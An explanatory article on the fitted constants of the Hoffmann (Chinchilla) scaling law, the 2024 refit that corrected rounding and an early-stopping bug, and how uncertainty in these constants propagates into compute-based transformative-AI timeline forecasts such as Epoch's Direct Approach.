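# Uncertainty in scaling-law constants and its effect on AI timeline forecasts

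## What is a compute-optimal scaling law, and how does a timeline forecast use one?

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how well a machine-learning model will perform from its size, its training data or the computation used to train it. Researchers train many fairly small models and fit a curve to the results. AI developers then use the curve to plan bigger models. Some forecasters extend it far past any existing model to estimate how much computation an advanced capability would take, then work out when somebody could afford that much. The forecast date depends on a few fitted numbers, most often those that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) obtained from a little over 400 training runs in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*.

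### The Hoffmann law

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions, and a loss of 1.92 nats corresponds to a typical probability (a geometric mean) of about 15% on the right token.

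Three quantities drive the loss. N is the number of parameters, the weights that training adjusts. D is the number of tokens that the model processes in training. C is the training compute in FLOP (floating-point operations, single additions or multiplications). A simple rule ties them together, which goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Running the model forward costs about two FLOP per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass that computes the adjustments costs about twice as much again. That makes six:

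C = 6ND

The rule is a good approximation. Hoffmann and colleagues counted every operation for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals were between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND.

Their law for the loss is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that no model can remove because a passage can continue in more than one way. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. These two terms make up the reducible loss. The law's five fitted constants are E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found these unrounded values in the source files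 of Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 paper, which prints the exponents as 0.34 and 0.28.

By the formula, DeepMind's Gopher had too many parameters and too few training tokens for its compute. It had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives a size penalty of 0.053 nats, a data penalty of 0.221, and a predicted loss of 1.97. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size penalty is 0.085, its data penalty is 0.142, and its predicted loss is 1.92.

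### The compute-optimal frontier

For any fixed C there is a best split between parameters and tokens, the compute-optimal one. Finding it takes one derivative. Since C = 6ND, a choice of N fixes D at C/(6N), and the loss becomes a function of N alone:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the second term shrinks and the third grows. The minimum lies where the derivative is zero, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Solving for N, and then for D, gives the frontier:

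N_opt = G·(C/6)^a and D_opt = G^(−1)·(C/6)^b

with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)), a = β/(α+β) and b = α/(α+β). The exponents a and b add up to one, so whatever share of extra compute does not go into parameters goes into tokens.

A forecaster needs one more step, because a forecast turns on the loss rather than on the split. Putting N_opt into the size penalty gives A·G^(−α)·(C/6)^(−αa), and putting D_opt into the data penalty gives B·G^β·(C/6)^(−βb). The exponents αa and βb are the same number, αβ/(α+β). Call it γ, the frontier exponent. Both penalties therefore fall at the same rate, and their sum is a single power law in compute:

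L − E = K·(C/6)^(−γ), with K = A·G^(−α) + B·G^β

The constants above give G ≈ 1.30, K ≈ 814 and γ ≈ 0.155. Increasing compute tenfold therefore cuts the reducible loss by 30%, and halving that loss takes nearly 90 times the compute. For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the formulas give an optimum of 40 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, with 0.225 nats of reducible loss remaining.

The exponent γ describes the loss above E. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) points out that a plain power law fitted to the total loss in the same data, with no E term, has an exponent of only about 0.05. The two exponents are easy to confuse, and using the wrong one would make a forecast badly wrong.

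### How Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (Hoffmann et al., 2022) estimates in three ways the best split of compute between parameters and training tokens, using models of 70 million to over 16 billion parameters trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens.

In the first approach, they trained each of a fixed set of model sizes for four different lengths. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss, then fitted power laws to the model sizes and token counts of those runs. In the second approach, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. For each budget, they fitted a parabola to loss against model size to find the size with the lowest loss. In the third approach, they pooled the final losses from both sets of experiments and fitted the five-constant formula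 to them, using the Huber loss, an error measure that gives outliers little weight.

| Estimate | Exponent for parameters, a | Exponent for tokens, b |
|---|---|---|
| Approach 1: lowest loss at each compute level | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Approach 2: fixed compute budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Approach 3: fit of the full formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues (2020) | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The last row was the accepted answer until then. Under Kaplan and colleagues' exponents, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model more than five times bigger and train it on less than twice as much text. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, the developer should roughly triple both. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes much of the gap to Kaplan and colleagues leaving the embedding parameters (the table that turns tokens into vectors) out of their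 count while working with small models. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues) also attributes part of the gap to details of the training procedure.

The three approaches estimated that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters. It beat Gopher, a model four times its size, on nearly everything they measured. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

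That success is good evidence for the split but weaker evidence for the five constants, because the loss hardly changes near the best split. If Gopher's budget is spent on a model with 70 billion parameters instead of the 40 billion that the third approach recommends, the formula predicts a loss only 0.003 nats higher. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed the same flatness in their own runs. The recommended split also changes little when the parameter counts do. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found three ways of reading the parameter counts in the 2022 paper, up to 15.2% apart, and got a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter with all three. A developer can therefore get a good model from poor constants, but a forecaster who runs the formula backwards over many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) doesn't have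 the same margin for error. Only the third approach yields all five constants, since the first two estimate the split without fitting the loss formula.

### From a target loss to a date

To make a compute-based forecast, the forecaster first picks a capability, commonly transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI whose wide deployment would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. They then decide what loss a model with that capability would reach, and use the scaling law to convert that loss into a training compute requirement. Separately, they project how much compute the largest training runs will use in each coming year. The forecast date is the year in which the projected compute passes the requirement.

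Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, built a forecast of this kind, which is the basis of the research group Epoch's Direct Approach. They set the target loss by asking how much text an expert judge would need to tell a model's writing from a person's. Their projection combines algorithmic progress, cheaper hardware and growth in what developers are willing to spend. They regard the resulting compute requirement as a soft upper bound, because there may be easier ways for a model to become transformative than imitating people this closely.

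The scaling law does its work in the middle of this chain, and it does so in reverse. Let r be the target reducible loss. Solving the frontier formula for compute gives

C = 6·(K/r)^(1/γ)

The exponent is now 1/γ, about 6.5, so the factor by which K/r is off is raised to that power, and any error in γ changes the exponent.

To see what a small change in γ does, start from a compute level C₀ inside the data, where the runs themselves show the reducible loss to be about r₀. Any acceptable fit has to pass near that point, which means that K and γ cannot vary independently: a steeper curve needs a larger K. Writing the formula relative to the known point makes K drop out:

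log₁₀(C/C₀) = log₁₀(r₀/r)/γ

The left side is the number of orders of magnitude between the data and the target. An error of 1% in γ changes that number by about 1%, so the error in orders of magnitude grows in proportion to the distance. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) uses synthetic training runs to show the corresponding effect on predicted loss, where the uncertainty band widens with the logarithm of the distance from the fitted runs.

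Pearce and Song give two values of γ for the Hoffmann law. The original constants imply 0.155. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues refit the law to correct errors in the original fitting, and their constants imply 0.178. The table applies both values to increasingly distant targets.

| Target reducible loss, as a share of r₀ | Orders of magnitude beyond C₀ if γ = 0.155 | The same if γ = 0.178 | Ratio of the two compute requirements |
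|---|---|---|---|
| 9/10 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 1.1 |
| 1/2 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 1/10 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| 1/100 | 12.9 | 11.2 | 46 |

A developer planning the next model needs only the first two rows, where the choice of γ barely matters. Forecasts of transformative AI can fall in the lower two. The largest models in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments had about 16 billion parameters and the longest runs used about 500 billion tokens, so no run can have used much more than 5 × 10²² FLOP. A requirement of 10³² FLOP would be more than nine orders of magnitude larger.

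The change in γ alone understates the effect of the refit, which also raises E from 1.69 to 1.82, so less of the observed loss is reducible. At Gopher's budget, the reducible loss is 0.225 nats under the original constants and only 0.157 under the refitted ones. For a target of r = 0.01 nats, the required compute is about 3 × 10³² FLOP under the original constants and about 3 × 10³⁰ under the refitted ones, a factor of a hundred. If the compute of the largest runs grew by half an order of magnitude a year (a round number for illustration), this change in the fit to one set of experiments would move the forecast date by four years, with the same target and compute projection.

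This problem has existed since the laws were introduced. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues extended two of their fitted trends until they crossed, and took the crossing as the point where the trends had to break down. They put it at about 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, or 9 × 10²³ FLOP, but warned that it could move by an order of magnitude in either direction depending on the exact exponents.

### Fixed numbers or a distribution

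A point estimate is a single number used for an uncertain quantity. For example, a forecaster might put β = 0.2849 into the frontier formula and compute a requirement from it. The forecaster need not believe that β is exactly 0.2849, but the requirement is the same as if it were.

There are two reasons to doubt such a number. The first is sampling uncertainty, which arises because the constants were fitted to a finite number of noisy training runs. Another 400 runs of the same kind would have given slightly different constants. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated this uncertainty by reading 240 of the original data points off a published figure, drawing 4,000 random samples from them (with repeats allowed), and refitting the law to each sample. They estimated β at 0.366 with a standard error of 0.02, which more training runs would reduce.

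Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the formula is right and whether it holds outside the data it was fitted to. More runs of the same kind would not remove it. For example, no amount of compute reaches a total loss of 1.5 nats under the Hoffmann law, where E is 1.69, but a finite amount does under the formula Kaplan and colleagues used, which has no E. They knew their trend had to level off somewhere, because natural language has non-zero entropy, but their runs showed no sign of where.

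The Hoffmann law may also be inaccurate when extrapolated. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in their frontier, where straight lines through the first, middle and last third of its points had different slopes, but they left the bend out of their formula. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the law's predictions for held-out runs got worse as the compute gap between those runs and the fitted ones grew. That paper promotes a rival formula, so its result calls for some caution, but the test is relevant to timeline forecasts because they also extrapolate beyond the fitted runs.

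Sampling uncertainty is the easier of the two to turn into a probability distribution. A forecaster can draw many sets of constants, compute a requirement from each, and report the spread. The draws have to come from a joint distribution over all five constants that keeps their correlations, because a high γ paired with a low K may describe a curve that misses the data altogether. This method can shift the centre of a forecast as well as widen it. For a target at a tenth of r₀, with γ at 0.155 ± 0.02, the low value of γ adds almost a full order of magnitude to the requirement, while the high value removes only about three quarters of one. Symmetric uncertainty in γ therefore skews the compute requirement upwards and the forecast towards later dates.

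Barnett and Besiroglu's 2023 calculation took both the formula and its constants as correct, though they wrote that it would be appropriate to be uncertain about both. They suspected that a larger uncertainty was how closely and for how long a model must imitate people before it counts as transformative. Whether a forecast should treat the constants as fixed numbers or as a distribution depends a good deal on whether they were right about that. If uncertainty about this target alone can change the compute requirement by many orders of magnitude, a spread of one or two from the constants may hardly affect the forecast date. If a forecaster uses a narrower range for the target, the constants could account for most of the error.

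## How did the Direct Approach treat the Hoffmann constants?

The two versions of the Direct Approach convert a judgement about writing into a compute requirement in the same way, but they treat the Hoffmann constants differently. Barnett and Besiroglu's February 2023 calculation uses fixed values for the constants. Epoch's later interactive model, released in May 2023 according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, draws four of the five constants at random.

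### From imitation to a target loss

The method assumes that if nobody can tell a model's work on a task from a human expert's, the model is at least as competent at the task as the expert. If the model were less competent, its work would differ in ways a judge could detect. Alan Turing's imitation game rests on the same idea, and Sempere's *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) lists it among the method's key assumptions. The converse doesn't hold, since a program can play Go superbly without playing like a person.

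Writing scientific papers is the most important task for the Direct Approach, because Epoch's researchers think AI that could automate science would probably be transformative. Research also involves designing experiments and collecting data. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, his post presenting the method on the forum LessWrong, Barnett counted these steps as part of the writing because good, honest papers presumably come from a process that includes them. A commenter replied that most science requires looking at the world, and that training on whatever data does produce human-level reasoning might follow a different scaling law. Barnett agreed, and said he had no scaling data for anything better than the text Hoffmann and colleagues used.

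The next step is to measure how far the model's text is from human text. Let p be the probabilities with which human writers continue a passage, and q the probabilities the model assigns. The model's average loss on human text is the cross-entropy H(p, q), which has two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of human text. KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(p/q) over text that people wrote, and it is zero only when p and q are identical. Barnett and Besiroglu take E in the Hoffmann law to be the entropy and the reducible loss to be the KL divergence.

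This makes the loss a measure of evidence about whether a person or the model wrote a text. An ideal judge knows both distributions and starts with even odds. If people would use a particular next word 20% of the time and the model would use it 10% of the time, seeing that word adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the judge's log odds that a person wrote the text. Over a long human text, the judge gains an average of KL(p‖q) nats of evidence per token.

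The judge stops on reaching 90% confidence either way, when the log odds hit +ln 9 or −ln 9. Statisticians call this a sequential probability ratio test, and Barnett and Besiroglu trace it to Abraham Wald's work in 1945. To find out how long it takes, suppose that a person did write the text. The judge ends up right 90% of the time and wrong 10% of the time, so the final log odds average

0.9·ln 9 − 0.1·ln 9 = 0.8·ln 9 ≈ 1.76

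By a result called Wald's identity, this average equals the expected number of tokens times the average gain per token. Dividing gives

expected tokens for an ideal judge ≈ 1.76/KL

The result is approximate because the last token usually pushes the judge's confidence slightly past the threshold. Chinchilla's predicted reducible loss is 0.227 nats, so an ideal judge would need about eight tokens to recognise its writing. A judge who required 99% confidence would need about 4.5/KL tokens.

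The formula uses KL(p‖q), which can be estimated from the training loss, but if the model wrote the text, the relevant divergence is KL(q‖p). The two are usually close when the distributions are close. The derivation also assumes independent samples, and words in a text are not independent. Barnett and Besiroglu handle this by treating language as a stationary ergodic process, roughly one whose statistics stay the same over time and show up in any long enough sample, though they acknowledge that real language isn't like that. A LessWrong commenter thought the simplification probably biased the forecast towards earlier dates, because it ignores how text depends on events outside the text.

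### The human judge and the required length

Human judges fall well short of the ideal one. Barnett and Besiroglu represent this with a slowdown factor s, which is at least 1 and divides every piece of evidence:

ln(posterior odds) = ln(prior odds) + ln(Bayes factor)/s

The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two probabilities, p/q. A judge with s = 10 learns a tenth as much from each token as an ideal judge, and so needs ten times as many tokens. A judge who notices only one piece of evidence in ten, but uses it perfectly, also needs ten times as many on average.

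The number of tokens that a particular judge needs, s·1.76/KL, is the model's k-performance. In Barnett and Besiroglu's chess example, a program has a k-performance of 250 moves if a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell its play from another grandmaster's. Most games are shorter than that, so the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster or better.

"The Direct Approach" had no measurement of s but proposed an experiment to get one. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it, with rewards for speed and good calibration. Dividing the number of words they needed by the number an ideal judge would need would give s. The experiment would also test whether s stays the same for different models, as the method assumes.

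Barnett used a rougher method for his own estimate. He suggested asking how long a text Chinchilla could write while reasoning coherently about 90% of the time. Someone who thought it could write a tweet but not a short blog post would conclude that s was at least 10 but less than 50. He then followed the corresponding lines on a chart of k-performance against compute until they reached the length of a scientific manuscript. Those lines come from the Hoffmann law with fixed constants. From this he judged 10⁴⁰ FLOP to be a reasonable hard upper bound for training TAI, with a central estimate of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵.

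The compute requirement follows from choosing the k-performance that a transformative model would need. Call it k. The target reducible loss is then r = 1.76·s/k, and the frontier formula gives

C = 6·(K·k/(1.76·s))^(1/γ)

A, B, α and β all enter the calculation through K and γ. E drops out because the target is a distance above E rather than a total loss.

E can still be a source of error. Another LessWrong commenter objected that E is only the loss that one architecture and training method would approach on one dataset, which need not be the entropy of language. Barnett answered that the two should be equal for a sufficiently flexible class of models. He conceded that Hoffmann and colleagues' models probably wouldn't reach that entropy, partly because they can take only a limited stretch of text into account. If the true entropy is δ nats lower than E, the KL divergence can't fall below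 δ and k-performance can't exceed 1.76·s/δ, however much compute a developer uses. With s = 53 and δ = 0.01, the ceiling is about 9,300 tokens, less than half the median k that Barnett and Besiroglu later used. Their formula would still give a finite compute requirement for that median.

### The 2023 paper: fixed constants

Barnett and Besiroglu gave k and s probability distributions but treated the Hoffmann constants as fixed. They asked members of the Epoch team for estimates and averaged the answers. Both distributions are lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal distribution. For k, the 15th percentile is 3,129 tokens and the 85th is 141,714. For s, those percentiles are 9.85 and 289.05.

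The table's entries are compute requirements in FLOP, calculated by putting the percentiles and medians of these distributions into the formula with the unrounded Hoffmann constants (γ ≈ 0.155 and K ≈ 814).

| Required k-performance | s = 9.85 (15th percentile) | s = 53 (median) | s = 289 (85th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,129 tokens (15th percentile) | 10^34.2 | 10^29.4 | 10^24.7 |
| 21,000 tokens (median) | 10^39.5 | 10^34.8 | 10^30.0 |
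| 141,714 tokens (85th percentile) | 10^44.9 | 10^40.1 | 10^35.4 |

The compute requirement spans twenty orders of magnitude even with the constants held fixed. Because k-performance grows only as C^0.155, a model needs almost three million times the compute for its text to pass as human-written for ten times as many tokens. Barnett and Besiroglu describe this relationship as linear, which is true on the logarithmic axes of their chart.

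Because k and s are lognormal, the compute requirement is too, and a simple formula gives its spread. The standard deviation is 6.9 orders of magnitude, and the middle 80% of the distribution runs from about 10²⁶ FLOP to above 10⁴³. Barnett and Besiroglu criticize Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which used biological comparisons such as the computation done by the brain, for a requirement that spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, but their own range isn't obviously much narrower.

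This helps explain why they weren't more worried about the constants. They had general doubts about the formula and its fitted values, and pointed out that the law strictly applies only to the models and dataset it was fitted to. But they suspected that the required k was even more uncertain, since for many tasks "we may have only intuition to rely upon". They didn't calculate the size of either uncertainty, but under their own distributions, k alone gives the requirement a standard deviation of 5.2 orders of magnitude and s alone gives it 4.6, so the constants would have to be very uncertain to contribute as much.

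But the constants also determine how much k and s affect the forecast. A factor of ten in k becomes 6.5 orders of magnitude of compute because 1/γ is 6.5. With the frontier exponent implied by Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, about 0.178, the same distributions for k and s produce a standard deviation of 6.0 instead of 6.9. A steeper law would make the forecast narrower as well as lower, so the two sources of uncertainty don't simply add.

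The requirement is sensitive to rounding. Using the printed exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, instead of the unrounded ones nearly doubles the requirement in the middle cell of the table, from 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP to about 1.1 × 10³⁵. That increase is small next to a spread of twenty orders of magnitude, but it comes from changing the two exponents by only 0.001 and 0.005.

A reader of Barnett's LessWrong post asked how far he was taking the scaling law as an assumption "rather than as something you can assign uncertainty over". The thread has no direct reply. In the post, Barnett lists the law among the inputs that still needed confirmation and says he wouldn't put too much trust in it. He told another commenter that he relied on Hoffmann and colleagues' results only because they were the best scaling data then available, and that the post was more about the method than its conclusions. His calculation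 treated the constants as known even though he did not regard them that way, so its spread does not include his uncertainty about them.

The claim that the requirement is a soft upper bound also depends on the scaling law being right. There may be an easier route than imitation, which is a reason to expect the method to overestimate the requirement. But if reducible loss falls more slowly at large scale than the constants predict, imitation will take more compute than calculated. The true requirement could then exceed the bound if no easier route is found.

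### The interactive model: sampled constants

Epoch AI runs its interactive model many times, drawing a new value for each uncertain input in every run. These are the inputs to the compute requirement:

| Input | Distribution |
|---|---|
| A | Normal, mean printed as 306, standard deviation 25 |
| B | Normal, mean 411, standard deviation 25 |
| α | Normal, mean 0.34, standard deviation 0.05 |
| β | Normal, mean 0.28, standard deviation 0.05 |
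| Required k-performance | Lognormal, 80% between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens |
| Slowdown factor | Lognormal, median 53.1, 15th percentile 9.84, 85th percentile 290 |

The distributions for k and s match the 2023 ones apart from rounding, although Epoch AI describes k by a different pair of percentiles. It anchors k to the average scientific paper, which it estimates at 8.4 pages, or about 5,600 tokens. The median k is nearly four times that. E has no distribution, and none is needed because E isn't in the formula.

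Epoch AI doesn't explain where the standard deviations of 25 for A and B and 0.05 for α and β came from. It calls its inputs "illustrative and highly speculative guesses" that take into account the difference between internet text, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained on, and scientific text. That suggests the spread is meant to cover some structural uncertainty as well as sampling uncertainty, though Epoch AI doesn't separate the two. The exponents get much more relative spread than the coefficients. The standard deviation is 15% of α and 18% of β, but about 6% of A or B.

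The printed mean for A, 306, is almost certainly a misprint. Hoffmann and colleagues' value is 406.4, which is four of the model's own standard deviations higher, and the other three means match theirs after rounding. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, copied Epoch's Python notebook and ran it with several sets of constants for *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024), a walk-through of the method. Its table of the original set has A = 406 with the same spread of 25, which supports the misprint reading. The check isn't conclusive, because the group also found that the notebook and the interactive model give different results. Epoch AI's page has other slips. For example, its appendix still draws spending growth from a distribution that matches a range replaced in October 2023, according to the page's list of changes. If the model did use 306, the median requirement would be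 lower by a factor of about 2.3.

The Direct Approach appears to draw the four Hoffmann constants independently, which would leave out how constants fitted to the same data depend on one another. Epoch AI describes four separate normal distributions and mentions no correlation between them. The appendix specifies the draws for investment, algorithms and hardware, but not those for the constants.

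Convergence Analysis noted that users of the interactive model could change k and s but not the constants. Users therefore could not turn off the sampling on the web page to see what difference it made.

### What happens to the distribution afterwards

Epoch AI adjusts the compute requirement twice before using it, and both adjustments alter the effect of the constants.

The first accounts for TAI not having arrived yet. Under the 2023 distributions with fixed constants, about 8% of the probability lies below 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training run at the time. A LessWrong commenter had noticed the problem in the original notebook, where TAI had a 12% chance of having already arrived and only an 11% chance of arriving between then and 2027. Barnett replied that he had derived the requirement without looking at what it implied about the past, and didn't yet know the best way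 to correct it.

Cutting the distribution off at 10²⁵ would have been simple. But anyone who sees 10²⁵ FLOP fail to produce TAI should also become more doubtful about 2 × 10²⁵, and a sharp cut leaves no room for that. In an appendix, Barnett and Besiroglu instead treat the arrival of TAI as a random event whose rate rises with the size of training runs. The interactive model makes the rate proportional to F^0.3, where F is the compute of the largest run. Suppose that for a requirement T the rate is (F/T)^0.3 per year, so that a year of runs at F = T brings one arrival on average. Then

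chance of no TAI so far = exp(−Σ years × (F/T)^0.3)

Epoch AI sums over eight years at 10¹⁷ FLOP, two years at 10²³ and one year at 10²⁵. The chance of having seen no TAI is then about 22% if the requirement T is 10²⁵ FLOP, 68% if it is 10²⁷ and 95% if it is 10³⁰. The update therefore removes most of the probability at low requirements and little of it at high ones. A draw with a low requirement loses weight in the same way whether the requirement is low because of steep exponents or because of a very poor judge.

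The second adjustment, which Epoch AI added in July 2023, corrects for the method giving an upper bound when the forecast needs a central estimate. Epoch AI thought the bound unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high, if deep-learning models that predict text remain the dominant approach. It scales the distribution by 5/7 around 10²⁵, which amounts to

log₁₀(new C) = 25 + (5/7)·(log₁₀(old C) − 25)

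The adjustment lowers a requirement of 10³² FLOP to 10³⁰, and one of 10³⁹ to 10³⁵. The correction grows with the size of the requirement, so a draw of 10⁴⁶ comes down by six orders of magnitude, which is more than "a few". Measured in orders of magnitude, every difference between draws also shrinks by two sevenths, including differences that come from the constants. If two sets of constants put the requirement seven orders of magnitude apart, the gap in the forecast is only five. The adjustment therefore makes the constants matter less, though the reason for it is unrelated to how well they are known.

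What remains is a requirement in effective FLOP, the amount of compute that would be needed with 2023 algorithms. In each run, Epoch AI compares it with the product of three projections for each year:

- **Spending.** The largest training run costs $61 million in 2023. Spending then grows until it approaches a limit, drawn from a distribution with 80% of its probability between 0.0137% and 1.46% of gross world product.
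- **Hardware.** A dollar buys about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2023, and more as chips improve and become more specialised.
- **Algorithms.** Efficiency improves at a baseline of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, the estimated rate for computer vision. The model multiplies this by a random factor for the difference between vision and potentially transformative models, and slows the growth as it nears a random limit.

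The probability of TAI by a given year is the share of runs in which the product exceeds the requirement. With the default inputs, the median year is 2029, though Epoch AI says this output isn't its all-things-considered view.

Comparing the two versions of the Direct Approach doesn't reveal how sampling the constants changes that date, because the interactive model also added the 5/7 adjustment, and Epoch AI later changed the inputs for spending and algorithmic progress. Epoch AI published no run that fixed the constants and kept everything else the same.

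The centre of the distribution is also out of date. In April 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues, including both people who wrote the 2023 paper, said that many results built on Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted values may need revision. They named Epoch's own upper bound on the compute needed to automate research as one such result. Convergence Analysis reported that Epoch intended to put the corrected constants into the interactive model. But the last change Epoch lists is from March 2024, a month before the refit came out, and the page still has the old means.

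## How precisely did Hoffmann et al. measure their own constants?

Hoffmann and colleagues measured their constants much less precisely than they reported. For the exponent a, which sets how fast the best model size grows with compute, they gave an 80% interval from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the law in April 2024 and got 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018. Their values for E and β differed from the originals by about four standard errors. The second version of their paper, from May 2024, explains what had gone wrong.

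When Besiroglu and colleagues announced their result, they listed work by others that had already used the faulty constants to weigh the cost of training a model against the cost of running it, to estimate the carbon footprint of training, and to argue that developers might run out of text.

### Reading the runs off a figure

Besiroglu and colleagues extracted their data from a scatter plot in the 2022 paper, where each dot is a training run. A dot's horizontal position gives the run's compute, its height gives the model's size, and its colour gives the final loss. The plot is a vector graphic, so a short program can read each dot's position and colour from the file. They calculated the number of tokens by dividing compute by six times the model size. They recovered 245 of the 400 or more runs this way.

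Reading the data off the chart loses some precision. The vertical axis has labels but no tick marks, so the replicators assumed that the middle of each label lines up with its value. The colour scale has 256 shades for losses between 2 and 5, which limits each reading to an accuracy of about 0.01 nats. Colour errors should largely average out over a couple of hundred runs. A misplaced axis would be worse, because it would distort all the model sizes consistently.

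The replicators left five runs out of their main fit. These runs used about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train models far too large for that budget, with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and their losses were up to 70% higher than those of other runs with similar compute. Nobody has explained why their losses were so high.

For the other 240 runs, the replicators copied the original fitting procedure, including the Huber loss. This penalises errors by their square up to a threshold of about 0.1% of a run's loss, and in proportion to their size above it. Hoffmann and colleagues had found that a higher threshold made the formula fit the small runs too closely and predict larger held-out runs poorly.

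The standard errors in the table come from the replicators' 4,000 resampled fits.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Refit | Standard error of the refit | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 | 4.1 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 | 0.6 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 | 1.3 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 | 4.0 |

B changes most, by a factor of five, but the data constrain B so loosely that this is barely more than one standard error. Only the gaps in E and β are hard to explain by chance. Besiroglu and colleagues also tested all the constants together. If the original values were the true best fit, a random sample of 240 runs would give constants this different with a probability below 10⁻⁴⁸. That figure assumes the errors follow a normal distribution extremely far into its tails, so it is safer to read it as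 "very unlikely". The joint test is much more decisive than the separate ones because the errors in the constants are correlated.

### Rounding, and an optimiser that stopped early

The first version of the replication compared the refit with the constants printed in the 2022 paper, and the printed constants missed the data badly. Most of the trouble came from rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28. That looks harmless, but β is the exponent on a very large number. For a run of 10¹¹ tokens, the rounding multiplies the data penalty by

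(10¹¹)^0.0049 ≈ 1.13

That is a bias of 13%, which raises the penalty from 0.30 to 0.34 nats.

Most of the visible misfit disappears with the unrounded constants. Besiroglu and colleagues compared the fits by log likelihood, which measures how probable the observed losses are under each fit. The log likelihood is 562 with the rounded constants, 838 with the unrounded ones and 880 with the refit. Rounding therefore accounts for 276 of the 318 points between the printed constants and the best fit. The remaining 42-point difference is too small to notice on a plot, but it means the observed losses are about 10¹⁸ times more probable under the refit than under the unrounded constants.

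The remaining gap came from a bug. A fitting program adjusts the constants step by step to minimise the total error, but Hoffmann and colleagues had it minimise the average error per run instead of the sum. Both have their minimum at the same constants, but the program stops when further steps would improve the result by less than a preset amount. The errors were already tiny, since under this Huber loss a run whose predicted loss is 1% off contributes only about 0.00001. Dividing by the number of runs, 400 or more, pushed the remaining improvements below the stopping threshold while the constants were still some way from their best values.

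Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the 2022 paper, confirmed this explanation after the first version of the replication appeared. The replicators also said they can reproduce the original constants by making the same mistake on their rebuilt data, which is good evidence that the rebuilt data are close to the real data.

The early stop matters more for a forecast than the rounding does, although rounding worsened the fit far more. Rounding moves the frontier exponent γ only from 0.155 to 0.154, while correcting the early stop moves it from 0.155 to 0.178. A forecaster who checked the unrounded formula against a plot of the runs would not have noticed the early-stop error.

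### An interval that needed 600,000 runs

The bug also produced the narrow interval for a. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that interval by drawing 80% of their runs at random, refitting the law, repeating this 100 times, and taking the 10th and 90th percentiles of the results. But each refit also stopped early, with the constants still close to their starting values, so all 100 gave nearly the same answer and the spread between them reflected very little of the noise in the data.

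Besiroglu and colleagues doubted this interval before they knew about the bug. Their own standard error for a, 0.018, corresponds to an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, or 50 times the published width. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval 50 times narrower would require 50² = 2,500 times as many runs as the 240 in their fit, or 600,000. Hoffmann and colleagues probably had between 400 and 500. (The paper prints the multiplier as 2,116, which is 46² and would give about 508,000 runs.)

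The resampling method can't explain much of the gap between the reported spread and the true standard error. If Hoffmann et al. drew each 80% subsample without replacement, which the paper doesn't specify, the spread would be about half the true standard error, which still leaves a factor of 25 unexplained.

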